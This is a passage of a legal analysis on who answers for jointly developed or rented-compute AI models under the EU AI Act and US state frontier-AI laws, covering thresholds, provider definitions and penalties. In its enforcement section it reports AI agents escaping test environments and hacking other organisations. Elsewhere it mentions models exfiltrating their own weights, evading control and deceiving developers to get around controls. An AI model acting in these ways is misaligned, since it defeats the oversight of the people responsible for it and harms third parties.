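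Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use billing and technical records to check whether a customer has passed a compute threshold, so their proposal does not depend on reading customers' code or data. They acknowledge that more detailed checks would need further research. Under their proposal, a regulator would set the rules, so providers would not have to define harm to humanity themselves.

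### Objections on privacy, competition and feasibility

Collecting these records could still expose trade secrets. A competitor might be able to infer from the size and timing of a training run when a new model is coming. A law requiring SpaceX to monitor Anthropic's work in detail would give SpaceX a reason to collect the information Anthropic most needs to keep from it. Tenants could instead send the sensitive details directly to a government body, and the landlord would confirm only the number of chips and the hours of use. This would reduce the risk, and the government would not have to rely entirely on the tenant's account.

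A duty to cut off dangerous customers also gives a compute provider more power over customers that compete with it. The provider could exaggerate a risk to delay a rival's model, or demand better commercial terms for continuing service. Having an independent party make the decision and allowing a quick appeal would help, though even a quick appeal takes time, which is a problem when the danger is urgent. Smaller cloud companies would find the cost of screening harder to bear than Amazon or Google would. Rules that apply only to American providers could also push foreign customers to suppliers elsewhere.

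Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. More efficient methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold catches fewer dangerous models over time. A company can also stay under the threshold by dividing its work between suppliers or training a modest amount on top of someone else's base model. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases, but also many harmless projects.

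These objections are much weaker against a duty to physically secure the data center, identify large customers and keep access records. The compute provider already has to do some of this to run its business, and its customers cannot easily do it instead. The developer, or an outside evaluator with access to the model, is better placed to run dangerous-capability evaluations.

### What is in force now

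No US federal rule appears to require a compute provider to test an American customer's model or check that the customer has a safety framework. Export controls and sanctions restrict whom providers can serve. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that cloud companies may need a licence if they know a customer will train a model for certain military-intelligence or weapons purposes on behalf of a party based in China or another restricted country. These rules concern the customer and the intended use, so they would not stop an American lab from training a dangerous model for ordinary commercial reasons.

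The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, and a company does not become a provider just by renting out chips. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires many cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. It could help protect model weights in a rented data centre in Europe, but it does not require companies to assess what the model can do.

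## Who answers for a jointly developed model under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act places the duties for a model on its provider. For a joint model, the provider is usually the partner that coordinated the work, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). But the Commission judges each case separately, and it does not appear to have published a decision on a joint model. A partner that is not the provider has no duties under these rules, even if it did most of the training.

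### The definition of a provider

Under Article 3(3) of the Act, a provider can be a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". A joint company qualifies. "Other body" may also cover an alliance that its members never registered as a company, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from one with no money of its own.

To be the provider, an organization must develop the model or have someone else develop it. A company that pays a contractor to do all the training can therefore be the provider. The Act sets no minimum share of the work, so it is unclear how much a partner must contribute to count as a developer.

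The provider must also place the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if it is supplied through an online service, download, chatbot or phone app. The same applies if the model is used internally in a way that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A partner could therefore place a joint model on the market by using it internally, for example to decide insurance claims. The provider can be based anywhere, but one from outside the EU has to appoint a representative there.

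Lastly, the provider acts "under its own name or trademark". Partners can arrange this part most easily, since they choose the brand.

A partner that only helps train a model is probably not covered by the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules apply only to providers that place a model on the EU market, and in the Commission's own example the provider both develops the model and releases it. The definition of "provider" is ambiguous, however, about companies that develop a model themselves. Its condition about marketing a model under one's own brand could apply only to a company that has a model developed for it, in which case every co-developer would be a provider, whether or not it released the model.

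### The Commission's rule for collaborations

One of the European Commission's four short examples in paragraph 51 covers joint work. If a collaboration or consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider, but the consortium itself might be.

This rule suits an open research project such as BigScience, in which the company Hugging Face coordinated more than a thousand researchers. It fits two rival labs less well. LexBlog describes the rule as covering models developed "by or for" a consortium, but the Commission wrote only about models developed for one. Two companies that train the model themselves can perhaps rely on it by analogy.

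The Commission did not define "coordinator". The term could mean the company that runs the training, the one that chairs the steering committee or the one that holds the final weights. According to a footnote, the Commission may treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. It could reasonably do the same when identifying the coordinator.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that disagrees may have to go to court.

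The Commission does not appear to have revised the rule. Its listing for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed the July 2025 version in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, but it describes the same compute criterion, so the law firm probably got the year wrong. The firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments to the Act mentions no change to the definition of a provider.

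The compute thresholds may change sooner. The Commission made reviewing them a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays a report on an internal note.

### Four difficult cases

Two companies might work without a coordinator, splitting the training equally, making every decision jointly and each keeping a copy of the weights. If only one sells the model in the EU under its own name, that company is probably the provider under the ordinary definition. If they use a shared brand, the Commission could treat the partnership as the provider or look for whichever company was really in charge. The partners could reduce the doubt by naming a coordinator in their contract. The Commission would probably take this into account, though much less if the named company controlled neither the training nor the weights.

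The provider is harder to identify when two companies release the same model under different names. If company A releases the model in March and company B releases identical weights under another name in May, then on a strict reading only A is the provider, because it supplied the model first. But B also developed the model and sells it under its own name, so it looks like a provider in every other respect. Under Article 25, a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system already on the market takes on the provider's duties, but the chapter on general-purpose models has no such rule.

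A model with published weights still has a provider. A company that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider, even if downloads are free. The Act exempts some open-source providers from keeping technical documentation and appointing an EU representative. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which are the ones frontier labs are most likely to build together. Which company is the provider of Nvidia and Mistral's planned open model may depend on who uploads it and under whose name.

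One partner may also want to stay out of the EU. If A supplies a model to B outside the EU and B builds it into a product for Europe, the European Commission normally regards A as the model's provider. B becomes the provider only if A has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model in the EU, including as part of other companies' products.

The Commission wrote this rule for suppliers and customers. If it is applied to co-developers, B could be responsible for A's part of the training without having access to A's records. B should get those records before it accepts the exclusion. The exclusion must also be believable, which it would not be if A took a share of B's European revenue.

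Labs cannot easily keep an open model out of the EU, because people can download the weights from almost anywhere. A licence that bars European use would probably not count as open source under the Act, since the Commission accepts few restrictions on who may use an open model.

### Can one model have two providers?

The Act's definition of "provider" does not limit a model to one provider. Two companies can develop a model together and each release it under its own name. EU lawyers also try to interpret a law so that it achieves its purpose, and holding both companies responsible would make it harder for either to blame the other. It could also place duties on the partner that has the relevant information, even if another partner coordinated the project.

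There are reasons to think a jointly developed model has only one provider under the AI Act. A model can enter the market for the first time only once. In the Commission's example of a consortium, the provider is a single entity, either the coordinator or the consortium. The Act has no explicit rules for joint providers, whereas EU privacy law has them for companies that jointly control personal data. Two providers could also file conflicting notifications about the same model, and the Act has no procedure for deciding between them.

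The argument for a single provider seems stronger when one partner clearly releases the model first. If both release it on the same day, or one product carries both names, choosing one would be arbitrary and the argument for two providers is stronger. Treating the consortium as the provider would avoid the choice, but the Act does not establish whether each member would then have to perform every duty or pay the whole fine.

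Until a court decides, partners that both plan to release a model in the EU would be wise to act as if both were providers. They could send the Commission one notification with both their names and a description of who does what. Provider status does not determine who compensates people harmed by the model, because the guidelines do not apply to liability law.

### Adding up the partners' compute

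The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once developers have used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train it. The threshold applies to the model's total training compute, regardless of who paid for the chips.

The European Commission accepts two common ways to estimate compute. One, which the earlier estimate for Colossus 1 used, multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieve. A partner with 10,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak would reach 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations in about 12 days.

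The other method calculates compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For many large language models, compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion tokens also takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If three partners each contribute 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations to training a joint model, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. The model passes the 10²⁵ threshold even though no partner's contribution would have passed it alone.

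The total generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes. If a partner generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If the partners combine weights from several models, the compute used to train those weights counts too.

The Commission does not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers. It also excludes compute used to make publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data. Training a "teacher" model does not count either if the joint model learns only from the teacher's outputs, a method called distillation.

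In the table, two partners each use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the joint model, and the third uses the same amount in different ways.

| What the third partner does | How much of its compute counts | Total for the joint model | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the shared model further | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Trains its own model, whose weights the partners merge into the joint one | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
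| Spends 2.5 × 10²⁴ on private synthetic data and the rest on training | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Does the same, but publishes the synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Trains a teacher model for distillation | Only the compute for generating the teacher's private outputs | Slightly above 8 × 10²⁴ | Probably not |

The third and fourth rows could describe the same model, and publishing the data would take it below the threshold without making it any safer. Even without the presumption, a model has systemic-risk status if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

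Rough estimates could also place a joint model below the threshold when its true compute is above it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. If all three partners report 3.2 × 10²⁴ instead of the true 4 × 10²⁴, each estimate is within that margin, but the reported total is 9.6 × 10²⁴, below the 10²⁵ threshold, while the true total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. Partners near the threshold should therefore share the records behind their estimates. Some may regard these records as trade secrets, so the provider needs a contractual right to see them.

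### When a partner changes the model later

Suppose A is the provider of this 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model and B later trains its own copy further. B becomes the provider of the modified model if this training uses more than a third of the original compute, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. B could use as much compute as it contributed to the original model without exceeding that threshold.

If B cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk. A co-developer can usually ask its partners, so B would have trouble claiming it could not know.

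Once B crosses the threshold, it must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. Its general paperwork, such as technical documentation, only has to cover the changes.

The one-third threshold does not apply to A, because further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The same is true of work that B does on A's behalf. If A uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model on virology papers, A has to keep assessing the risks. If B does the same for its own purposes, it probably does not become a provider, even if the modified model is just as dangerous.

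The European Commission set the threshold where it thought the original provider could no longer reasonably foresee how a modification would change the systemic risk. This seems to imply that A should consider smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. But A may never hear about B's work unless their contract requires B to report it.

The one-third figure is only an indicator. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could treat B as a provider after a small but dangerous change. However, the Commission's FAQ on the guidelines presents the one-third figure as the condition for becoming a provider. A modifier that relied on the FAQ could reasonably complain if the Commission later applied the broader test.

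The final guidelines also dropped a rule that would have helped with joint models. Under the April 2025 draft, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), anyone whose modification first took a model past 10²⁵ FLOP would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

Under the final version of the guidelines, B could take a joint model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and add 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would put the modified model above the threshold for systemic risk, but B would probably not be its provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines also do not explain whether to add together modifications by different partners.

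### What the provider has to do

The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the compute before the main training run, so the two weeks may start before training does. In the three-partner example, this would happen if the partners had planned all their contributions from the start. If the third partner joined later, the two weeks would probably start once its contribution made passing the threshold reasonably likely.

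This timing is awkward for partners that have not decided who will release the model, because they may not know which of them is the provider. They would do better to choose the provider before training begins.

The notification has to give the estimated compute and explain the calculation. The provider can argue that the model does not present systemic risk, but it cannot base that argument on planned safeguards, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

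The provider must also evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. These duties begin with the main training run and continue after release. Another partner can run the tests under a contract, but the provider still answers to the Commission for the results.

Providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out. If someone steals a checkpoint from B's computers, A may have to report it, so B needs to tell A quickly.

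The provider must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, even if it leases the hardware or leaves it with a partner. The Act also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, which are harder to prepare when several companies supply that data.

### Who has signed the Code of Practice?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet their legal duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, assess risks throughout the model's life, apply safeguards and security controls, use external evaluations and report serious incidents. They also send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model.

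The European Commission focuses its checks of companies that sign the Code on whether they follow it, and may reduce a fine because of what they have done under it. However, signing does not prove compliance with the Act. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance in another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

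More than two dozen companies had signed the code of practice by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta declined. The table compares the partnerships described earlier with the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories. Other companies may have signed since then.

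| Partnership | On the August 2025 list | Not on the list | Likely provider in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI and Cursor | xAI, for the safety and security chapter only | Cursor | SpaceXAI, because the model carries its Grok brand |
| Nvidia and Mistral | Mistral | Nvidia | Unclear until they release the model |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Both | Neither is missing | OpenAI, for the GPT models it develops and sells |
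| Apple and Google | Google | Apple | Google if it supplies a finished model, Apple if Google develops one on Apple's behalf |

A partner's signature of the Code does not bind the provider. For example, Mistral's signature would not commit Nvidia if Nvidia turned out to be the provider of the model they are building together. The partners could agree by contract to follow the Code anyway, but the Commission would still treat Nvidia as a non-signatory.

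### Dividing the Code's four responsibilities

Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter concerns who within a provider manages systemic risk. Signatories must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance, and describe the arrangement in their safety framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment using its purpose, the Code's wording, related law and practice in other safety-critical industries.

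The report concerns responsibility within one provider, so applying it to a joint venture takes some interpretation. Oversight means supervising how the organisation manages its risks, which the board of a joint company could do. Partners that work under a contract have separate boards, so they would need a joint committee with direct access to the models and the power to stop the project.

Risk owners manage particular risks, so it makes sense to choose them from the company that controls the relevant work. For example, the head of security at the company that stores the weights could own the risk of theft, and the leader of post-training could own the risk that the model helps with biological weapons. If both partners store copies of the weights, each copy needs a risk owner.

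The people responsible for support and monitoring help the risk owners and check their progress. A small joint team could do this if it had access to both companies' records. Assurance is an independent check on whether the system works. One partner's internal auditors would find it hard to inspect the other, so an outside auditor who reports to both seems more suitable.

The main difficulty is that some of these people will not work for the provider. The provider cannot instruct or dismiss a partner's head of security, yet it is responsible if that person does the job badly. It needs a contractual right to demand changes, and probably to suspend the partner's access to the model.

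Commitment 8 requires the provider to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. In a joint project, this may mean reserving time on one partner's chips for a risk owner employed by another. The provider must also promote a healthy risk culture. That could be difficult with seconded engineers, who may hesitate to report a problem that would delay their own employer's product.

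### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

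The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion would risk a fine of €3 billion, while a new joint company with no revenue would risk only €15 million if the Commission counted its turnover alone. The guidelines do not address whether its owners' turnover would count. Large partners may therefore be tempted to make a small company the provider, which is a good reason for the Commission to look at who controls the project.

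The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their evaluation, incident and security duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, later said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

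The first major test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, where AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Office could open investigations in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

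Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, since under them a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court might give more weight to the exemption.

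Partners developing a joint model may exchange and test checkpoints for months before a release. If the exemption covers that period, the Commission may have little power over a model that escapes from a partner's test environment.

The AI Office can get information from sources other than the provider. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that in August the Office opened channels for public complaints, for complaints from companies that build on a model, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel is open to people who work with AI providers, which could include a partner's staff. A partner that builds the joint model into its own product could perhaps also complain about its co-developer.

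A case may outlast the partnership it concerns, so partners should agree on who keeps the training and test records after the project ends, in case the provider needs them. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies could see the case file only through outside advisers, which would help protect a partner's trade secrets.

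## Who counts as the developer under United States law?

US state laws place safety duties on whoever trains a frontier model, so a company can have duties even if it never releases the model. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law takes effect in stages from the same day. So far, no federal law overrides them. The state laws' definitions are clear enough when one company trains its own model, but they can give odd results when several companies share the training.

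### The definitions in California and New York

The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Four definitions determine who has duties and how many:

- A "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.
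- A "frontier developer" is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". That person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold.
- A "large frontier developer" is one that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
- An "affiliate" is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries.

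Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's four definitions almost word for word. Unlike SB 53, it also defines "person", which can be a company, a joint venture or any "group of persons acting in concert".

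### Illinois and the threat of federal pre-emption

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses New York's definition of a person but defines a frontier developer more simply, as someone who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications".

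Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first description fits a lab working alone fairly well, but when several labs build a model together, small differences in the laws' wording can decide whether anyone counts as its developer.

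Congress could still replace these laws. In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

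After an executive order on a national AI policy, the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit to challenge Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). That case concerns a different kind of law, and an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

### Who has "trained" a joint model?

Suppose company A designs a training run and chooses the data, while company B runs the cluster, starts the job and fixes problems as they arise. A has at least initiated the training, and B has arguably carried it out. Both could be frontier developers, since the definition doesn't limit a model to one. However, some other clauses refer to a model evading the control of "its frontier developer", which suggests lawmakers had a single company in mind.

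Read literally, the compute requirement in California's SB 53 could leave a jointly trained frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose three partners each use 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train one model. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model. But whether a partner is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and no partner has used more than 10²⁶.

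A court would probably try to avoid that result, because SB 53 calls for a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes. It could count the whole run towards each partner, or treat the partnership as one person. New York's definition of a person makes this easier, since the three companies are plainly a group acting in concert, and the group used all 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Illinois uses the same definition and does not clearly require each partner to pass the threshold itself.

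Post-training by a second company raises a similar problem. If A trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and B adds 2 × 10²⁵, the finished model passes the threshold, but it is unclear whether B used enough computing power to count as its developer. SB 53 includes the original training run when measuring a model's computing power, and its definition of a developer refers back to that rule, which supports counting A's operations towards B's total.

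However, the same reading would make anyone who lightly fine-tuned a very large open model a frontier developer. The legislature probably did not intend that, because it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A's position is also uncertain, because if the partners planned B's work from the start, A arguably initiated the training of the finished model as well.

California and New York both have ways to clarify who counts as the developer. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year and consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them. In New York, the Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules and enforce the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

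### Can a landlord be the developer?

A company that only rents out chips is probably not a frontier developer of its tenant's model. Anthropic designs and starts its own training, using computing power it leases from SpaceX. SpaceX may well be a frontier developer because of Grok, but its duties would then cover Grok, not Claude. None of the three laws contains the duties for cluster operators that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created.

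The landlord could count as a developer if it did more than supply machines. If its engineers ran the training or helped to design it, its role would resemble company B's in the earlier example. A lease that also gave the landlord a share in the model would strengthen the case for treating it as a developer, although ownership is not itself part of the definition.

### Does a joint company count as large?

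Suppose A and B set up a joint company, J, and each own half. J earned $20 million last year, A earned $8 billion and B earned $3 billion. J trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it is a frontier developer. Whether it is a large frontier developer depends on whether A or B controls it, but none of the three laws defines control.

Other laws define control in several ways. US merger-notification rules treat anyone with at least half of a company's voting shares as controlling it. California's Corporations Code generally defines control as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies, and a cybersecurity regulation from New York's Department of Financial Services uses much the same test. The table applies these tests and a simple majority rule to J.

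| Test for control | Who controls J? | Revenue counted | Is J large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the shares | Neither parent | $20 million | No |
| At least half of the shares | Both parents | $11.02 billion | Yes |
| Power to direct management, where A can break ties | A | $8.02 billion | Yes |
| Power to direct management, where every decision needs both parents | Unclear, since each can block the other but neither can direct J alone | $20 million, or $11.02 billion if joint control counts | Unclear |

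The power to direct management seems the most likely test in both California and New York. J's status would then depend on its shareholders' agreement, which the public may never see. If A appoints the chief executive or has the casting vote, J is probably large. If the parents share power equally, J could plausibly argue that it has no affiliates among them, but would take a considerable legal risk.

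New York and Illinois law could cover the parents in another way. If A, B and J trained the model in concert, the group could be the developer, and its members' combined revenue would be far above $500 million. A or B could also be a large frontier developer in its own right if its engineers designed or ran the training, but not just because it owns shares in J.

New York's original RAISE Act would have made it easier to settle whether J is a large developer. It defined large developers by compute, so J's heavy compute use could have qualified it regardless of revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced this definition with California's revenue test.

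### What the laws require

All frontier developers have some duties, but most of the demanding ones apply only to large developers.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework (large developers) | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Transparency report on release | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Same | Same |
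| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred | Same as New York |
| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Statement of who owns the developer (large developers) | No | Every two years | Every year |
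| Independent audit (large developers) | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |

The frameworks must cover "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

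Companies must report such harm when it occurs. They must also report stolen weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. They have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it hands a checkpoint to a partner for further development. The laws count a model as deployed only when a third party receives it to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, and they exclude transfers made mainly to develop or evaluate it. Partners can therefore exchange a dangerous model for months before they have to publish anything about it, though a large developer must still follow its framework and report on internal use.

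### Two developers with different frameworks

If both partners are large frontier developers, each must publish a framework for its own frontier models. The laws don't combine the frameworks or give priority to the stricter one. If partner A's framework calls for stronger safeguards at a certain test score and partner B's does not, A could face a penalty for continuing without them, while B could lawfully continue.

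If both companies release the model, each must publish a transparency report on its own website that summarises the risk assessments done under its own framework. They can share the underlying tests, and each can put the required information in a model card. If only A releases the model, B probably doesn't have to publish a transparency report, but it must still follow its framework and summarise the risks from any internal use.

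Both companies also have to report an incident involving the joint model. Each company's deadline depends on what it has discovered or has reason to believe, so B may not have to report an incident that only A knows about. Once B learns of it, New York law requires a report within 72 hours, which leaves little time for lawyers to argue about whether the information is confidential.

Partners could make their safety agreement enforceable under these laws by adding the same rule to both of their published frameworks. For example, the rule could require the stronger safeguards for the joint model if it crosses either company's threshold. Each company would then be legally required to follow the rule. If either company later made a material change to its framework, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

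Confidentiality clauses cannot override these duties. A developer may redact its published documents to protect its own trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. A promise to keep a partner's information secret is not one of these grounds, although Anthropic's voluntary policy allows redactions for that reason. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

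California and Illinois also bar frontier developers from signing contracts that stop safety staff from reporting a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. These rules cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on loan from a partner may have less protection. If the partner is not a frontier developer, these rules do not stop it from retaliating, though other employment laws might.

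Illinois's audits could give one partner a partial check on the other. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But each audit examines only one developer's compliance, so if A's auditor needs records that only B holds, A may be unable to provide them unless A's contract with B requires B to cooperate.

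### The June 2026 executive order

The federal rules for new models are voluntary, like the White House accord on "super intelligence". Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, defines a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability and has no compute threshold like the states'.

Developers that give the government access to a model before releasing it "to other trusted partners" can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order calls for protecting intellectual property and confidential information during this access, which might reassure a co-developer that its partner's submission would not expose its secrets.

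The order does not specify which partner should bring a shared model to the government, so presumably either could, unless their contract forbids it. It is also unclear whether a co-developer counts as a trusted partner. If it does, giving it the weights could count as a release, which is supposed to happen only after the government has seen the model. If it doesn't, both companies might use the model internally long before the government sees it.

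### Penalties and enforcement so far

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. Violations include missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaking its own framework. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and both add a penalty of $1,000 a day for missing or false ownership statements. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million for first and later violations.

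These fines for breaking the safety rules apply only to large developers, so J's revenue matters even for duties that every frontier developer has. If J is not a large developer, California still requires it to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. A whistleblower could still sue J for retaliation.

Only the state attorneys general can sue for the main penalties. New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for alleged harm. Co-developers would presumably use that argument against each other if a joint model caused a disaster.

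There appear to be no public penalties under SB 53 yet, and the New York and Illinois laws are not in force. California's first annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints are due from 1 January 2027, but they will be anonymised and may not show whether any case involved a joint model.

If Grok 4.5 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, SB 53 required SpaceXAI to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day of release. The model card is dated six days later, so SpaceXAI would have been late unless it had already published the summaries elsewhere. Cursor also offered the model to its users, and it would have needed its own transparency report if it had "trained" the model within the meaning of the law.

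### How the European approach differs

Under California law, a partner that trains a model but never releases it can be a frontier developer, with duties that begin during training. The same partner probably has no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The American laws may therefore apply to more of the companies in a research partnership that keeps its best model for internal use.

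EU law covers more models because its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. The joint model in the earlier European example, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, would be subject to the EU's strictest duties but would not be a frontier model in any of the three states. The EU also has no revenue test, so J could not avoid those duties by showing that neither parent controlled it.

The duties are more demanding in Europe. A provider has to evaluate a model with systemic risk and reduce the risks it finds, while the American laws mainly require large developers to publish their own rules and follow them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the American approach as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a reasonable argument for letting each developer choose its tests, but two partners could then choose incompatible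 ones.

Europe also has stronger enforcement powers. Its maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $240 million for company A on its revenue of $8 billion. The maximum for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million.

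## What duties come with pooled training data?

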